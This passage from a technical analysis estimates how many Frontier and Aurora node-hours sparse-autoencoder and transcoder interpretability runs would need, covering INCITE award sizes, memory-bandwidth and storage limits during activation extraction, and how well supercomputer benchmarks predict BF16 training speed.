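| The same, middle | 1.7 × 10²⁰ to 2.5 × 10²² (A) | 100–15,000 | 62–9,200 | 62–45,000 | 37–28,000 |
| The same, smallest | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ to 6.2 × 10²¹ (A) | 25–3,700 | 15–2,300 | 15–11,000 | 9–6,800 |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Haiku, cross-layer | 1.2–4.5 × 10²³ (A) | 73,000–272,000 | 44,000–165,000 | 44,000–816,000 | 26,000–496,000 |
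| Anthropic, 18-layer model, cross-layer | 1.8–7.4 × 10²¹ (A) | 1,100–4,500 | 660–2,700 | 650–13,000 | 400–8,200 |
| Anthropic's estimate for Gemma 2 2B, cross-layer | 3.8 × 10²⁰ (P) | 230 | 140 | 140–690 | 84–420 |
| Anthropic's estimate for Gemma 2 9B, cross-layer | 6.9 × 10²¹ (P) | 4,200 | 2,500 | 2,500–12,500 | 1,500–7,600 |
| *CLT-Forge*, Llama 3.2 1B | 3.8 × 10¹⁹ (D) | 23 | 14 | 14–69 | 8–42 |
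| Jing and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B | at most 1.3 × 10²⁰ (D) | at most 79 | at most 48 | at most 240 | at most 140 |
| The same, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | at most 4.0 × 10²⁰ (D) | at most 240 | at most 150 | at most 730 | at most 440 |
| *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, 90 autoencoders | at most 2.6 × 10²⁰ (D) | at most 160 | at most 96 | at most 470 | at most 290 |
| Chanin, longer runs, each | at most 4.3 × 10¹⁹ (D) | at most 26 | at most 16 | at most 78 | at most 47 |
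| The same, shorter runs, each | at most 1.1 × 10¹⁹ (D) | at most 7 | at most 4 | at most 20 | at most 12 |
| *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, whole project | at most 1.7 × 10²¹ (D) | at most 1,030 | at most 620 | at most 3,100 | at most 1,900 |
| *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, five transcoders | at most 5.0 × 10²⁰ (D) | at most 300 | at most 180 | at most 910 | at most 550 |

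Goodfire's autoencoders on DeepSeek R1 are missing because the company has not published enough to estimate their compute.

The "at most" entries are probably far too high. Their FLOP totals are based on the original GPUs running at peak speed, while the conversion is based on Frontier and Aurora running well below it. One of Chanin's longer runs took 12 H100-hours, which is about 8 Frontier node-hours at equal utilisation (derived), not 26.

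For the company runs, missing information adds more uncertainty than utilisation does. Raising utilisation from 10% to 50% divides any estimate by five, but the estimate for the largest Claude 3 Sonnet autoencoder varies by a factor of almost 150 at any fixed utilisation. The GPT-4 row also excludes the compute needed to run GPT-4 itself. If GPT-4 used as many parameters per token as GPT-3, a full forward pass over the training text would add about 8,500 node-hours on Frontier at 30% utilisation, or about 7,000 if OpenAI stopped at the layer it recorded, five sixths of the way through (derived, with the size assumed).

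### A year of capacity and a typical award

If every node ran all year, Frontier would supply 86 million node-hours and Aurora 93 million. At 30% utilisation, Gemma Scope would take 0.04% of Frontier's total or 0.025% of Aurora's (all figures derived). Maintenance and failures reduce the hours that users get, but Gemma Scope's share would still be very small.

No single project gets the whole machine, so it is more useful to compare these runs with the size of an award. The Department of Energy gives out much of the time through INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment), a yearly competition open to academic, government and industry researchers. OLCF's *INCITE 2027 Call for Proposals* (2026) offers up to 60% of the available node-hours on both machines. In the call for 2026, ALCF (2025) put typical awards at 500,000 to 1,000,000 node-hours on Frontier and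 Aurora.

In the 2026 awards, an astrophysics project at the University of California, Santa Cruz, received 470,000 node-hours on Frontier, according to OLCF (2026). A nuclear physics project led from Oak Ridge received 1,000,000 node-hours on Frontier and 1,200,000 on Aurora, according to the award list from INCITE (2026).

At 30% utilisation, training Gemma Scope would use 8% of the astrophysics award. The middle estimates for Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2, the GPT-4 autoencoder, the largest Claude 3 Sonnet autoencoder and the Haiku transcoder total about 346,000 node-hours on Frontier, so the same award could cover the final training runs of all five (derived). At 10% utilisation, the total would be just over a million node-hours, about as much as the nuclear physics project received on Frontier.

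*Democratizing AI* predicts from timings on Frontier that training an 80-billion-parameter language model on 2 trillion tokens would take 25.5 days on 1,024 nodes. That is 627,000 node-hours (derived), more than 16 times as many as Gemma Scope would take.

INCITE reviewers also look at how a program uses the machine. For the 2025 awards, the threshold was 20% of the machine. Allen and colleagues report that 16 early projects showed their programs could scale to at least 2,000 Aurora nodes. A suite of small, independent autoencoders has no single job that large, but a team could run thousands of them side by side. One of Aurora's machine-learning benchmarks works like this, with 48 separate copies of a program on each of 10,240 nodes. An applicant would have to persuade the reviewers that such a campaign needs a supercomputer. A separate track for early-career researchers receives 10% of the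 allocatable time, and INCITE announced 14 awards in it for 2026.

### What could multiply the bill

All the estimates so far assume BF16 arithmetic, one training run per autoencoder and tuned software. The table shows how the estimates for Gemma Scope change when each assumption fails (all figures are derived).

| Gemma Scope with | Frontier node-hours | Aurora node-hours |
|---|---|---|
| BF16, one run each, 30% utilisation | 38,000 | 23,000 |
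| FP32 arithmetic | 152,000 | 221,000 |
| Three runs of each autoencoder | 114,000 | 69,000 |
| 10% utilisation | 114,000 | 69,000 |
| All three changes | 1.4 million | 2.0 million |

Switching to FP32 would add more node-hours than any other single change. Frontier's matrix units are four times slower in FP32 than in BF16, and Aurora's measured rate drops by a factor of 9.5, so Aurora loses its advantage. A program that used Frontier's general vector units for FP32 instead would take eight times as long as in BF16. Aurora also supports TF32, a format with the range of FP32 but fewer significant digits, which would only double the node-hours (derived from Allen and colleagues' measurements). A team copying Gemma Scope may not need FP32 multiplication, since Google's chips probably rounded to BF16 when multiplying, despite the 32-bit settings.

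Repeated runs multiply the node-hours needed. Gemma Scope's total includes about five sparsity settings for each autoencoder, but not repeats with different random starting points, which Chanin found necessary for reliable comparisons. Sweeps at full size add even more node-hours. If Anthropic tried four learning rates on its largest Claude 3 Sonnet autoencoder, the middle estimate would rise from 32,000 to 128,000 node-hours on Frontier (derived, with the number of rates assumed).

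Low utilisation is the most likely problem when software is first moved to a new machine. Dash and colleagues started with a training library written for Nvidia GPUs. They had to translate its CUDA code into HIP, AMD's equivalent, and build some components in advance because the usual automatic method failed. They then ran an automated search for the best settings for their 175-billion-parameter model. Many trials ran out of memory, and the best reached about 22 TFLOP/s per GPU, or 11% of peak (derived, reading the paper's "22 FLOPS" as TFLOP/s). After further tuning, a model of the same size ran at 69 TFLOP/s.

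A single inefficient operation can have a similar effect. In a 320-billion-parameter model on Frontier, *Democratizing AI* found one matrix multiplication running at 6% of peak while the others reached 55%. The software library was storing one matrix in an order that the AMD routines handled poorly. Changing the order made that operation almost eight times faster and cut the computing time for each batch from 30.1 to 13.2 seconds. On Aurora, Vooturi and colleagues made training up to 1.71 times faster by rewriting the mixture-of-experts and optimiser code.

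If OpenAI's sparse kernels ran poorly on AMD's GPUs and a team used dense multiplication instead, the GPT-4 autoencoder would take 40,000 to 79,000 node-hours on Frontier rather than 6,600 to 13,300 (derived).

### A new case: Kimi K3.1 Pro

None of the runs above was done on a current frontier model with public weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a good test because of its size. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release on 5 November. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which the company had called the first open model in the 3-trillion-parameter class.

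Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion parameters used per token, and activation vectors of 7,168 numbers. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has the same total and uses about 104 billion parameters per token (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*), although it replaces some of the attention layers with a kind that needs less compute. The vector length is assumed to be the same, since further training does not normally change it.

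A full forward pass through the language model takes 2 × 104 × 10⁹ = 2.08 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. For an autoencoder as wide as OpenAI's, with 16,777,216 latents, ideal sparse kernels need 2 × n × d = 2.41 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, slightly more than the forward pass. Dense training needs 1.44 × 10¹² FLOP per token (all derived).

The table gives node-hours at 30% for three single-layer autoencoders, with Frontier first and Aurora second. The first two rows use the widths and token counts from Gemma Scope, and the third uses those from OpenAI's GPT-4 run. All node-hours are derived, and applying these settings to Kimi is an assumption.

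| Latents | Tokens | Extraction, full pass | Training, dense | Training, sparse kernels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 8 billion | 1,010 / 610 | 55 / 33 | 9 / 6 |
| 1,048,576 | 16 billion | 2,010 / 1,220 | 870 / 530 | 145 / 88 |
| 16,777,216 | 40 billion | 5,030 / 3,060 | 34,900 / 21,200 | 5,800 / 3,500 |

At 30% utilisation with sparse kernels, the largest autoencoder would take about 10,800 node-hours on Frontier, including extraction. It would take 32,500 at 10% utilisation and 6,500 at 50%. Dense training at 30% utilisation would take 39,900 node-hours, slightly more than all of Gemma Scope (all derived). Even that is only 8% of an award at the bottom of the typical INCITE range.

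Assuming 30% utilisation for both extraction and training is a simplification. At 16 bits per parameter, the model's weights fill 5.6 terabytes, so one copy needs at least 11 Frontier nodes or 8 Aurora nodes (derived). Those nodes must exchange data for every batch of text, so extraction may well run at a lower utilisation than training. The results would also be hard to store, because 40 billion vectors at 16 bits per number would fill about 570 terabytes, more than eleven times the standard quota for a project's shared work area on Frontier (derived).

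Stopping halfway through Kimi's 93 layers would roughly halve the node-hours needed for extraction, and several autoencoders could share one pass. Running Kimi over 8 billion tokens takes about 1,000 Frontier node-hours, and each additional autoencoder with 131,072 latents adds only 55 node-hours, even with dense training.

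## Is activation extraction limited by memory bandwidth?

Activation extraction is usually limited by the GPU's arithmetic speed rather than by memory bandwidth. The subject model runs over existing text, so a GPU can process thousands of tokens each time it fetches the model's weights from memory. Memory bandwidth becomes the limit when the model generates new text one token at a time. When a project records every layer at once, the file system can be the bottleneck instead.

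The node-hour estimates above assume that extraction runs at 30% of peak speed. A program that spends its time waiting for memory can run at less than 1% of peak. At that speed, extraction would take more than 30 times as many node-hours as estimated (derived).

### Where the assumption comes from

Running a trained language model is often said to be limited by memory bandwidth. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, attribute part of the problem to memory bandwidth growing more slowly than computing speed. Between 2012 and 2022, the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

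However, memory bandwidth is mainly a problem in the second of a chatbot's two phases. In the first, called prefill, the model processes all the tokens in the user's prompt together. In the second, called decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, running the whole network once for each. Ma and Patterson describe prefill as similar to training and often limited by arithmetic, and decode as limited by memory. Extracting activations from existing text involves only prefill.

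### The roofline model and the balance point

The roofline model is a simple way to find out which resource limits a program. A GPU can usually do arithmetic on some data while it fetches the next, so the slower of the two activities determines the time:

time ≈ max(FLOP ÷ peak speed, bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth).

If computation and memory transfers could not overlap at all, the total time would be the sum of the two, which is at most twice the time with full overlap, according to *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*.

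A program's arithmetic intensity is the number of FLOP it performs per byte moved. A chip's balance point is its peak speed divided by its memory bandwidth. When a program's intensity is below the balance point, memory bandwidth limits its speed, and the attainable speed rises in proportion to intensity. Above the balance point, the attainable speed is the chip's peak.

The table gives balance points for BF16 arithmetic. The last column is the highest share of peak speed that a program with an intensity of 32 FLOP per byte could reach. The balance points and the last column are derived.

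| GPU card | BF16 speed, TFLOP/s | Memory bandwidth, TB/s | Balance point, FLOP per byte | Ceiling at intensity 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI250X (Frontier) | 383 | 3.2 | 120 | 27% |
| Intel Max 1550 (Aurora) | 420 measured | 3.3 | 127 | 25% |
| AMD MI300A (El Capitan) | 981 | 5.3 | 185 | 17% |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 3.35 | 295 | 11% |

The figure for the MI250X depends slightly on rounding. AMD lists an 8,192-bit memory interface and a 1.6 GHz clock, which give 3.28 TB/s and a balance point of 117 (derived).

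Aurora's balance point is less certain. ALCF's *Single node "GPU-Peak" benchmarks* reports 2,645 TFLOP/s for a whole node, or 441 per card, which would raise the balance point to 134. The theoretical peak of 734 TFLOP/s would raise it to 222. The bandwidth is also uncertain. Martin's *Aurora Experiences and ALCF Update* (2025) gives 208.9 PB/s for all the GPUs, which matches the table, but Allen and colleagues' total for Aurora's high-bandwidth memory works out to at most 2.3 TB/s per card. At the measured speed, that lower bandwidth gives a balance point of about 180 (all derived).

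Every exascale card in the table has a lower balance point than the H100, so it needs less arithmetic per byte to reach its peak speed. Balance points have been rising as chips improve. The H100 is faster and has more bandwidth than Nvidia's earlier A100, but it also has a higher balance point, according to the survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). The same is true of AMD's MI300A compared with the MI250X.

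### Reading text in large batches

In BF16, each weight takes up two bytes, and the GPU performs two FLOP with it for every token. The arithmetic intensity is therefore about one FLOP per byte for each token that shares a single fetch of the weight from memory. An MI250X needs about 120 tokens per fetch to reach its balance point, and an H100 needs about 295.

On one of the eight GPUs in a Frontier node, fetching all the weights of Gemma 2 9B, which has 9.24 billion parameters, takes about 12 milliseconds at peak bandwidth. The arithmetic for one token takes about 0.1 milliseconds at peak speed, so a GPU that processes a single token spends nearly all its time waiting for weights. For a text of 1,024 tokens, the arithmetic takes 99 milliseconds, while fetching the weights still takes only 12 (all derived). Arithmetic is therefore the limit even for one text of ordinary length, and extraction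 jobs normally process many texts at once.

The one-FLOP-per-token rule ignores the activation vectors, which the GPU also has to read and write. For a batch of B tokens and a weight matrix with D rows and F columns, the full expression from How To Scale Your Model is

intensity = BDF ÷ (BD + DF + BF).

With B = 1,024 and a square matrix of 3,584 by 3,584, the intensity is about 650 instead of 1,024, which is still more than five times the MI250X's balance point. The number of tokens needed to reach the balance point rises only from 120 to 129 (all derived).

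Very short texts can fall below the threshold if the program processes them one at a time. Gao and colleagues used texts of 64 tokens. Processing these singly would limit an MI250X to about half its peak speed and an H100 to about a fifth (derived). Batching three of them would be enough for the MI250X to reach the threshold (derived).

Recording the activations adds little to the memory traffic. If a Frontier node runs Gemma 2 9B at 30% of peak and copies out the vectors from all three sites in every layer, it writes 47 GB/s, or 0.4% of its 12.8 TB/s memory bandwidth (derived).

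The roofline gives only an upper limit on performance. A program can be well above the balance point and still run at 30% of peak because of communication, poorly tuned kernels or power limits. Faster memory would do little to fix those problems.

### Generating new text

Some projects need text that the subject model wrote itself. For the chat versions of its autoencoders, Google DeepMind took users' prompts from two public collections and had each Gemma 3 chat model generate the responses, according to *Gemma Scope 2*. The model has to generate a response one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it.

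When a model generates one response at a time, the intensity is about one FLOP per byte, which limits an MI250X to at most 0.8% of its peak speed (derived). The usual remedy is to generate many responses at once, so that each step fetches the weights once and produces one token for every response. On an MI250X, the weight multiplications would reach the balance point at 120 simultaneous responses.

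Batching doesn't help with attention, because each response has its own key-value cache. This cache stores data about every earlier token, and the model must read it again at every step. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) explains that memory bandwidth therefore limits attention at any batch size, and that the reading time grows with the length of the text.

Cache size differs greatly between models. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) puts Kimi K3's cache at 22.9 GiB for a million tokens and that of Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model, at about 13 times as much. The caches for 120 Llama responses of 4,000 tokens each would take up about 150 GB, slightly more than the 140 GB of weights. Every step would have to read both, so the GPUs could reach at most about half their peak speed, even though the batch is large enough that reading the weights alone would not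 slow them down (derived).

Measurements from reinforcement learning, in which a model generates responses and then learns from them, show the difference between reading and generating text. *EfficientRollout* (2026) found that generation took nearly 70% of the total time on average. Another step calculates the probability the model assigned to each token of the finished responses. Like extraction, this step is a forward pass over existing text, and it uses the GPU's arithmetic units better than generation does. Generation also slows down towards the end of a batch, when only the longest responses are still running and few tokens share each fetch of the model's weights.

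A team needs to generate its text only once, however. It can save the responses as text and then run the model over them in large batches to record the activations. Generating a billion tokens of responses with Gemma 3 27B at 3% of peak speed (both figures are assumptions) would take about 330 node-hours on Frontier, ten times as long as running the model over the same text at 30%. That is about 0.2% of the 139,000 node-hours estimated for Gemma Scope 2's single-layer suites (all derived).

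### Mixture-of-experts models need larger batches

In a mixture-of-experts model, only the tokens that go to the same expert share a fetch of its weights. The average number of tokens per expert is

tokens in the batch × experts selected ÷ total experts.

*MegaScale-Infer* (Zhu, Jiang et al., 2025), a paper on serving mixture-of-experts models, gives the example of Mixtral 8x22B, which sends each token to two of eight experts. An A100 has a balance point of 156, so a batch of 156 tokens would be enough for an ordinary model to reach the GPU's peak speed. In Mixtral, each expert receives only 39 of those tokens on average, which limits the expert layers to 25% of peak speed.

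Newer models select a much smaller share of their experts. NVIDIA's *moonshotai kimi k2 instruct*, a description of an earlier Kimi model, lists 384 experts per layer, of which each token uses eight. To give every expert an average of 120 tokens, an MI250X system needs a batch of

120 × 384 ÷ 8 = 5,760 tokens.

An H100 system needs a batch of about 14,200 tokens. Counting the vectors that enter and leave each expert raises the Frontier figure to about 6,200 (all derived). Kimi K3 selects 16 of 896 experts, so it needs a batch of about 6,700 tokens on an MI250X (derived). These figures are averages, so memory bandwidth may still limit experts that receive few tokens.

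Storing the weights in a smaller format lowers the threshold. If the weights are 8-bit but the GPU still multiplies in BF16, each fetch moves half as many bytes, so half as many tokens are enough to reach the threshold.

On Frontier, six texts of 1,024 tokens would be a large enough batch for the model with 384 experts, so extraction from mixture-of-experts models doesn't have to be memory-bound. A large enough batch is much harder to reach when generating text, because 5,760 tokens per step requires generating 5,760 responses at once. LMSYS (2026), which develops software for serving language models, tested a trillion-parameter model that selected eight of 256 experts, using a typical batch size for each phase. The model processed 16,384 tokens at a time when reading and 512 when generating, which is an average of 512 tokens per expert for reading and 16 for generating (derived). On an MI250X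 with 16-bit weights, 16 tokens per expert would limit the expert layers to about 13% of peak speed (derived).

The network may be a bigger obstacle than memory bandwidth on an exascale machine. A trillion parameters at 16 bits fill 2 TB, so a copy of the 384-expert model needs about five Frontier nodes, and tokens often have to travel to experts on other nodes and back. If the nodes ran at 30% of peak and sent a separate 16-bit vector to each selected expert, each node would send about 79 GB/s over a network connection that carries 100 GB/s. Sending one copy of the vector to each destination node, and summing the experts' results there before returning them, would cut this to at most 49 GB/s (all derived).

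Aurora has more spare network bandwidth. Each node's connection carries 1.6 terabits per second (200 GB/s), twice as much as Frontier's, according to *Towards exascale fully relativistic pseudopotential density functional theory calculations* (2026). The model would fit on three nodes, and each would send about 108 GB/s with separate copies (derived).

### When writing the output becomes the limit

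Extraction turns a small amount of text into a very large amount of data. At 32 bits per number, one residual-stream vector of Gemma 2 9B takes up 3,584 × 4 = 14,336 bytes. The three sites in a layer together produce 11,264 numbers per token, so all 42 layers produce

11,264 × 42 × 4 ≈ 1.89 million bytes per token.

Assuming the original text takes about four bytes per token, recording one site produces about 3,600 times as much data as the text, and recording all 126 sites produces more than 470,000 times as much (derived).

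The next table compares this output with the speed of Aurora's storage, assuming full forward passes at 30% utilisation. All its figures are derived. Aurora has a 31 TB/s flash system and is also connected to Flare, a disk-based system that Allen and colleagues put at about 650 GB/s.

| | One site | All 126 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Output per token | 14.3 kB | 1.89 MB |
| Output per Frontier node | 0.36 GB/s | 47 GB/s |
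| Output per Aurora node | 0.59 GB/s | 77 GB/s |
| Aurora nodes needed to saturate the flash system | more than the machine has | 400 |
| Aurora nodes needed to saturate Flare | 1,100 | 8 |

Extracting activations from one site on all of Aurora's nodes would produce about 6 TB/s, a fifth of the flash system's peak bandwidth. Extracting them from all sites would produce about 820 TB/s, far more than any file system on the machine could handle. The nodes' network connections would have spare capacity in both cases.

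Users may not get the full 31 TB/s either. According to Lockwood's notes on Aurora, only 377 of the flash system's 1,024 servers were available to users, with 800 planned. If speed is proportional to the number of servers, 377 would provide about 11 TB/s, and about 150 nodes recording all sites would saturate them (derived).

A project the size of Gemma Scope wouldn't need that many nodes for extraction. Running Gemma 2 9B over 8 billion tokens takes about 54 node-hours on Aurora at 30% utilization, so ten nodes would finish in less than six hours. The output from all sites would be about 15 PB. The flash system could write that in about eight minutes at its theoretical peak, while Flare would need 6.5 hours (all derived). Finding 15 PB of free space would probably be harder than writing the data fast enough.

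Smaller models need more storage bandwidth because they produce more output per FLOP. Recording all sites of Gemma 2 2B at 30% utilisation would produce 61 GB/s per Frontier node, compared with 47 GB/s for the 9B model. A Frontier node running the much larger Kimi K3 at 30% utilisation would process about 2,200 tokens per second and, with 16-bit numbers, produce only about 32 MB/s from one site (all derived).

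### Store the activations or regenerate them?

Storing Gemma Scope's activations was typically at least ten times cheaper than extracting them again. Lieberum and colleagues expect this to hold in general, although the exact numbers depend on the model and the infrastructure. Storing the activations also let them vary the sparsity setting separately from other settings and retrain autoencoders whenever they wanted.

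Storing activations can save node-hours by letting a team train several autoencoders without rerunning the model. Running Gemma 2 9B over 8 billion tokens takes about 89 node-hours on Frontier at 30% utilization, while training an autoencoder with 131,072 latents on the resulting vectors takes about 27. A team that repeated the full pass for every autoencoder would therefore use about 116 node-hours each time (all derived). Stopping the pass at the recorded layer would reduce this, but even if that layer were halfway through the model, extraction would take more node-hours than training.

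Training on stored vectors requires disks that can deliver them fast enough. In Gemma Scope, reading 4,096 residual-stream vectors every 45 milliseconds takes about 1.2 GiB/s (derived), consistent with the figure of more than 1 GiB/s that Lieberum and colleagues gave for one autoencoder on Gemma 2 9B. An autoencoder with 16,384 latents needs an eighth of the compute per vector, so at the same utilisation it would need eight times the bandwidth, or almost 10 GiB/s (derived).

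Gemma Scope's shared data servers each read one continuous part of the dataset and kept batches ready in a buffer. If a job fell behind, for example after a crash, the servers could reread the data and supply the batches it had missed. As a result, the jobs didn't all see the same data in the same order, which the team considered a minor drawback compared with the gain in efficiency.

Sharing reads would also matter on Aurora. If every node trained one autoencoder with 131,072 latents at 30% utilisation, the machine would have to read about 20 TB/s. That is below the flash system's theoretical peak, but well above the 11 TB/s estimated for 377 servers. If groups of five autoencoders with different sparsity settings shared their data, the required rate would fall to about 4 TB/s (all derived).

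Frontier's standard project quota of 50 TB can hold about 3.5 billion residual-stream vectors from Gemma 2 9B at 32 bits, or 7 billion at 16 bits (derived). A team limited to that quota could instead send vectors directly from the nodes running the subject model to the nodes training the autoencoders. For one site, each extraction node would send 0.36 GB/s, less than 1% of its network capacity. A shuffling buffer of a million vectors, as used in Gemma Scope, would take up about 14 GB, which fits in the memory of one GPU (both derived). However, the team would have to decide in advance which autoencoders to train, because adding one later would require running the subject model again.

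### Goodfire's extraction system for a trillion-parameter model

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes a system for extracting activations from a very large model. The company recorded activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking for 3 billion tokens and then trained a sparse autoencoder on them. It used ten nodes with eight GPUs each, and each node processed 14,000 tokens per second. The run took six hours, or about 480 GPU-hours (derived), compared with close to a week for a simpler approach on the same hardware.

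Goodfire built the system by modifying SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models. It used the program only to process existing text. To get activations from the model's own responses, the company could generate the responses first and then extract from the finished text. Because the system didn't need to generate text, the engineers left out CUDA graphs, an SGLang feature that replays recorded sequences of GPU operations and mainly speeds up generation.

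Eight GPUs each held part of the weights, so during much of the computation each had only part of the result. Goodfire chose to record the residual stream just after the GPUs had combined their results at the end of an MLP block, so the system didn't need an extra step to assemble the full vector.

The next problem was moving the vectors to disk without stalling the forward pass. The forward pass copied each batch of vectors to a reserved area of GPU memory and then continued. One CPU thread moved the copies to CPU memory, and another compressed them and wrote them to disk. SGLang joins unrelated texts into one long batch and splits long texts into pieces, so the writing thread also had to match each vector to its original text and position.

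The compressed vectors took up about 33 TB, or 11 kB each. Each node therefore wrote about 154 MB/s (both derived), which would use less than 1% of a Frontier node's network capacity.

Memory bandwidth probably wasn't the limit either. Goodfire doesn't name the GPU model, but if it used H100s, the published throughput would be about 11% of their peak speed, counting 32 billion parameters per token. A trillion weights fit on eight H100s only at about four bits each, and the GPUs could then read all of them from memory in about 19 milliseconds. These reads would explain the published throughput only if each batch contained as few as 260 tokens or so (all derived), which is unlikely for software designed to combine many texts in a batch. Communication between the GPUs and the conversion of compressed weights are more plausible causes of the low speed.

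The same extraction would take about 116 node-hours on Frontier at 30% utilisation, or about 320 at the 11% estimated for Goodfire's system (derived).

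## Does autoencoder training suit hardware built for 64-bit benchmarks?

Autoencoder training mostly suits exascale machines. It doesn't use the 64-bit arithmetic on which their TOP500 ranking is based, but their GPUs also have matrix units for 16-bit numbers, and with those each machine runs 8 to 12 times faster than its TOP500 score. Dense training uses these units efficiently even with fairly small batches. Sparse kernels need larger batches to run efficiently because they do much less arithmetic per step while the optimiser moves just as much data.

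### What HPL, HPL-MxP and HPCG measure

The TOP500 ranks supercomputers by their speed on High-Performance Linpack (HPL), which solves a dense system of n linear equations, meaning that every equation can involve every unknown. The program must use 64-bit arithmetic (FP64) throughout. The score is the number of operations, about ⅔n³, divided by the running time. Nearly all of those operations occur in multiplications of large matrices, so HPL is a good guide to how fast a machine multiplies matrices in FP64.

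HPL-MxP, the mixed-precision benchmark used above to set Aurora's upper limit, must solve the same kind of linear system as HPL to the same accuracy. *HPL-MxP Benchmark* (Dongarra and Luszczek, 2025) describes two stages. The program first splits the matrix into two triangular factors, using precision as low as FP16, a 16-bit format that runs at the same speed as BF16 on these GPUs. The factors give a rough solution, which an iterative method then corrects in 64-bit arithmetic. The run is invalid if the correction takes more than 50 iterations. The score is HPL's operation count divided by the total time, including the corrections.

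The low-precision stage usually takes up most of the time in HPL-MxP. In Dongarra and Luszczek's example scheme, the main operation in this stage multiplies 16-bit matrices and adds the products in 32 bits. Neural networks usually train in the same way, so HPL-MxP approximates the arithmetic of AI training, as James notes in *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* (2026).

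HPCG (High-Performance Conjugate Gradient) solves a sparse system of equations, in which each equation involves only a few unknowns. For each matrix entry, the GPU fetches an 8-byte value and typically a 4-byte position, then does one multiplication and one addition. That is about 0.17 FLOP per byte (derived), so memory bandwidth limits the speed and most of the arithmetic units sit idle.

The next table gives the latest scores. The HPL scores come from Evertiq's *TOP500 Supercomputer List* (2026), the HPCG scores from TOP500's *HPCG* (2026), and the HPL-MxP scores from Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026), a Russian report on the November lists. The HPL and HPCG scores date from June, but the HPL top ten has not changed since then, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). The last three rows show how long Gemma Scope's 6.3 × 10²² FLOP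 would take at each speed (derived).

| | El Capitan | Frontier | Aurora |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPL, 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 1.809 | 1.353 | 1.012 |
| HPL-MxP, 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 16.7 | 11.4 | 11.6 |
| HPCG, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 17.41 | 14.05 | 5.61 |
| Gemma Scope at HPL speed | 9.7 hours | 12.9 hours | 17.3 hours |
| Gemma Scope at HPL-MxP speed | 1.0 hours | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Gemma Scope at HPCG speed | 42 days | 52 days | 130 days |

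Aurora's HPCG score understates its performance because the run used only 39% of the machine, according to Intel's 2024 announcement. Per node, all three machines reach between 1.3 and 1.6 TFLOP/s (derived).

### Which benchmark predicts training speed?

HPL-MxP is the best guide to dense training, which consists almost entirely of large 16-bit matrix multiplications. HPL can rank machines in the wrong order for this work. Frontier's HPL score is a third higher than Aurora's, but Aurora is slightly ahead on HPL-MxP. China's LineShine, which has no GPUs, ranks first on HPL but fourth on HPL-MxP. Its HPL-MxP score is only 3.6 times its HPL score, according to TOP500, compared with 8.4 times for Frontier, 9.2 times for El Capitan and 11.5 times for Aurora.

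Frontier's HPL-MxP score is about 75% of the published 16-bit peak of all its nodes (derived). *Democratizing AI* measured 65% for plain matrix multiplication, so 65% is not a hard limit. The node-hour estimates above assume 30%, which comes from language models. An autoencoder has no attention and far fewer small operations than a language model, and Gemma Scope's training reached 50.8% on Google's chips. A well-tuned dense program might therefore exceed 30% on Frontier.

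The benchmark is less encouraging for Aurora. An Aurora node has 65% more throughput than a Frontier node in the estimates above, but only about 6% more on HPL-MxP, using the 9,500 nodes that Allen and colleagues reported for Aurora. If the advantage were also 6% in autoencoder training, Gemma Scope would take about 36,000 node-hours on Aurora instead of 23,000 (all derived). But HPL-MxP also requires coordinating thousands of nodes on one problem, and most autoencoder jobs would need only one node or a few, so the true figure is probably between the two.

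Lockwood objects in *HPL MxP* that the benchmark mostly measures the speed of a chip's low-precision matrix units. Halving the number of bits in the main multiplication roughly doubles the score, although the program solves the same problem to the same accuracy. After 8-bit entries began to appear around November 2025, the rules changed to require at least 16 bits. The objection matters to scientists who need FP64, but for autoencoder training the speed of the matrix units is what matters. The 16-bit rule keeps the scores relevant to BF16.

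HPCG is a poor guide to the speed of autoencoder training as a whole, but it is a useful warning that some parts of training run far below a machine's HPL-MxP speed because they do very little arithmetic per byte of data moved.

### How much faster is BF16 than FP64?

The table compares peak speeds per card, in TFLOP per second. The AMD figures are for the matrix units, the Intel figures are measured rates from Aurora, and the Nvidia figures are the company's published peaks for dense matrices. The ratios in the fourth column are derived. The last column gives the measured HPL-MxP score divided by the HPL score for a machine that uses the card.

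| GPU card | FP64 | BF16 | BF16 ÷ FP64 | HPL-MxP ÷ HPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI250X | 95.7 | 383 | 4 | 8.4 (Frontier) |
| Intel Max 1550 | 29.2 | 420 | 14 | 11.5 (Aurora) |
| AMD MI300A | 122.6 | 981 | 8 | 9.2 (El Capitan) |
| Nvidia H100 | 67 | 989 | 15 | – |
| Nvidia B200 | 37 | 2,250 | 61 | 24.4 (CHIE-4) |

CHIE-4, which the Japanese company SoftBank built for AI work, had the largest gain on the list. Nvidia's newer B300 has an even higher ratio, well over 1,000 (derived), because its FP64 peak is only about 1.3 TFLOP/s.

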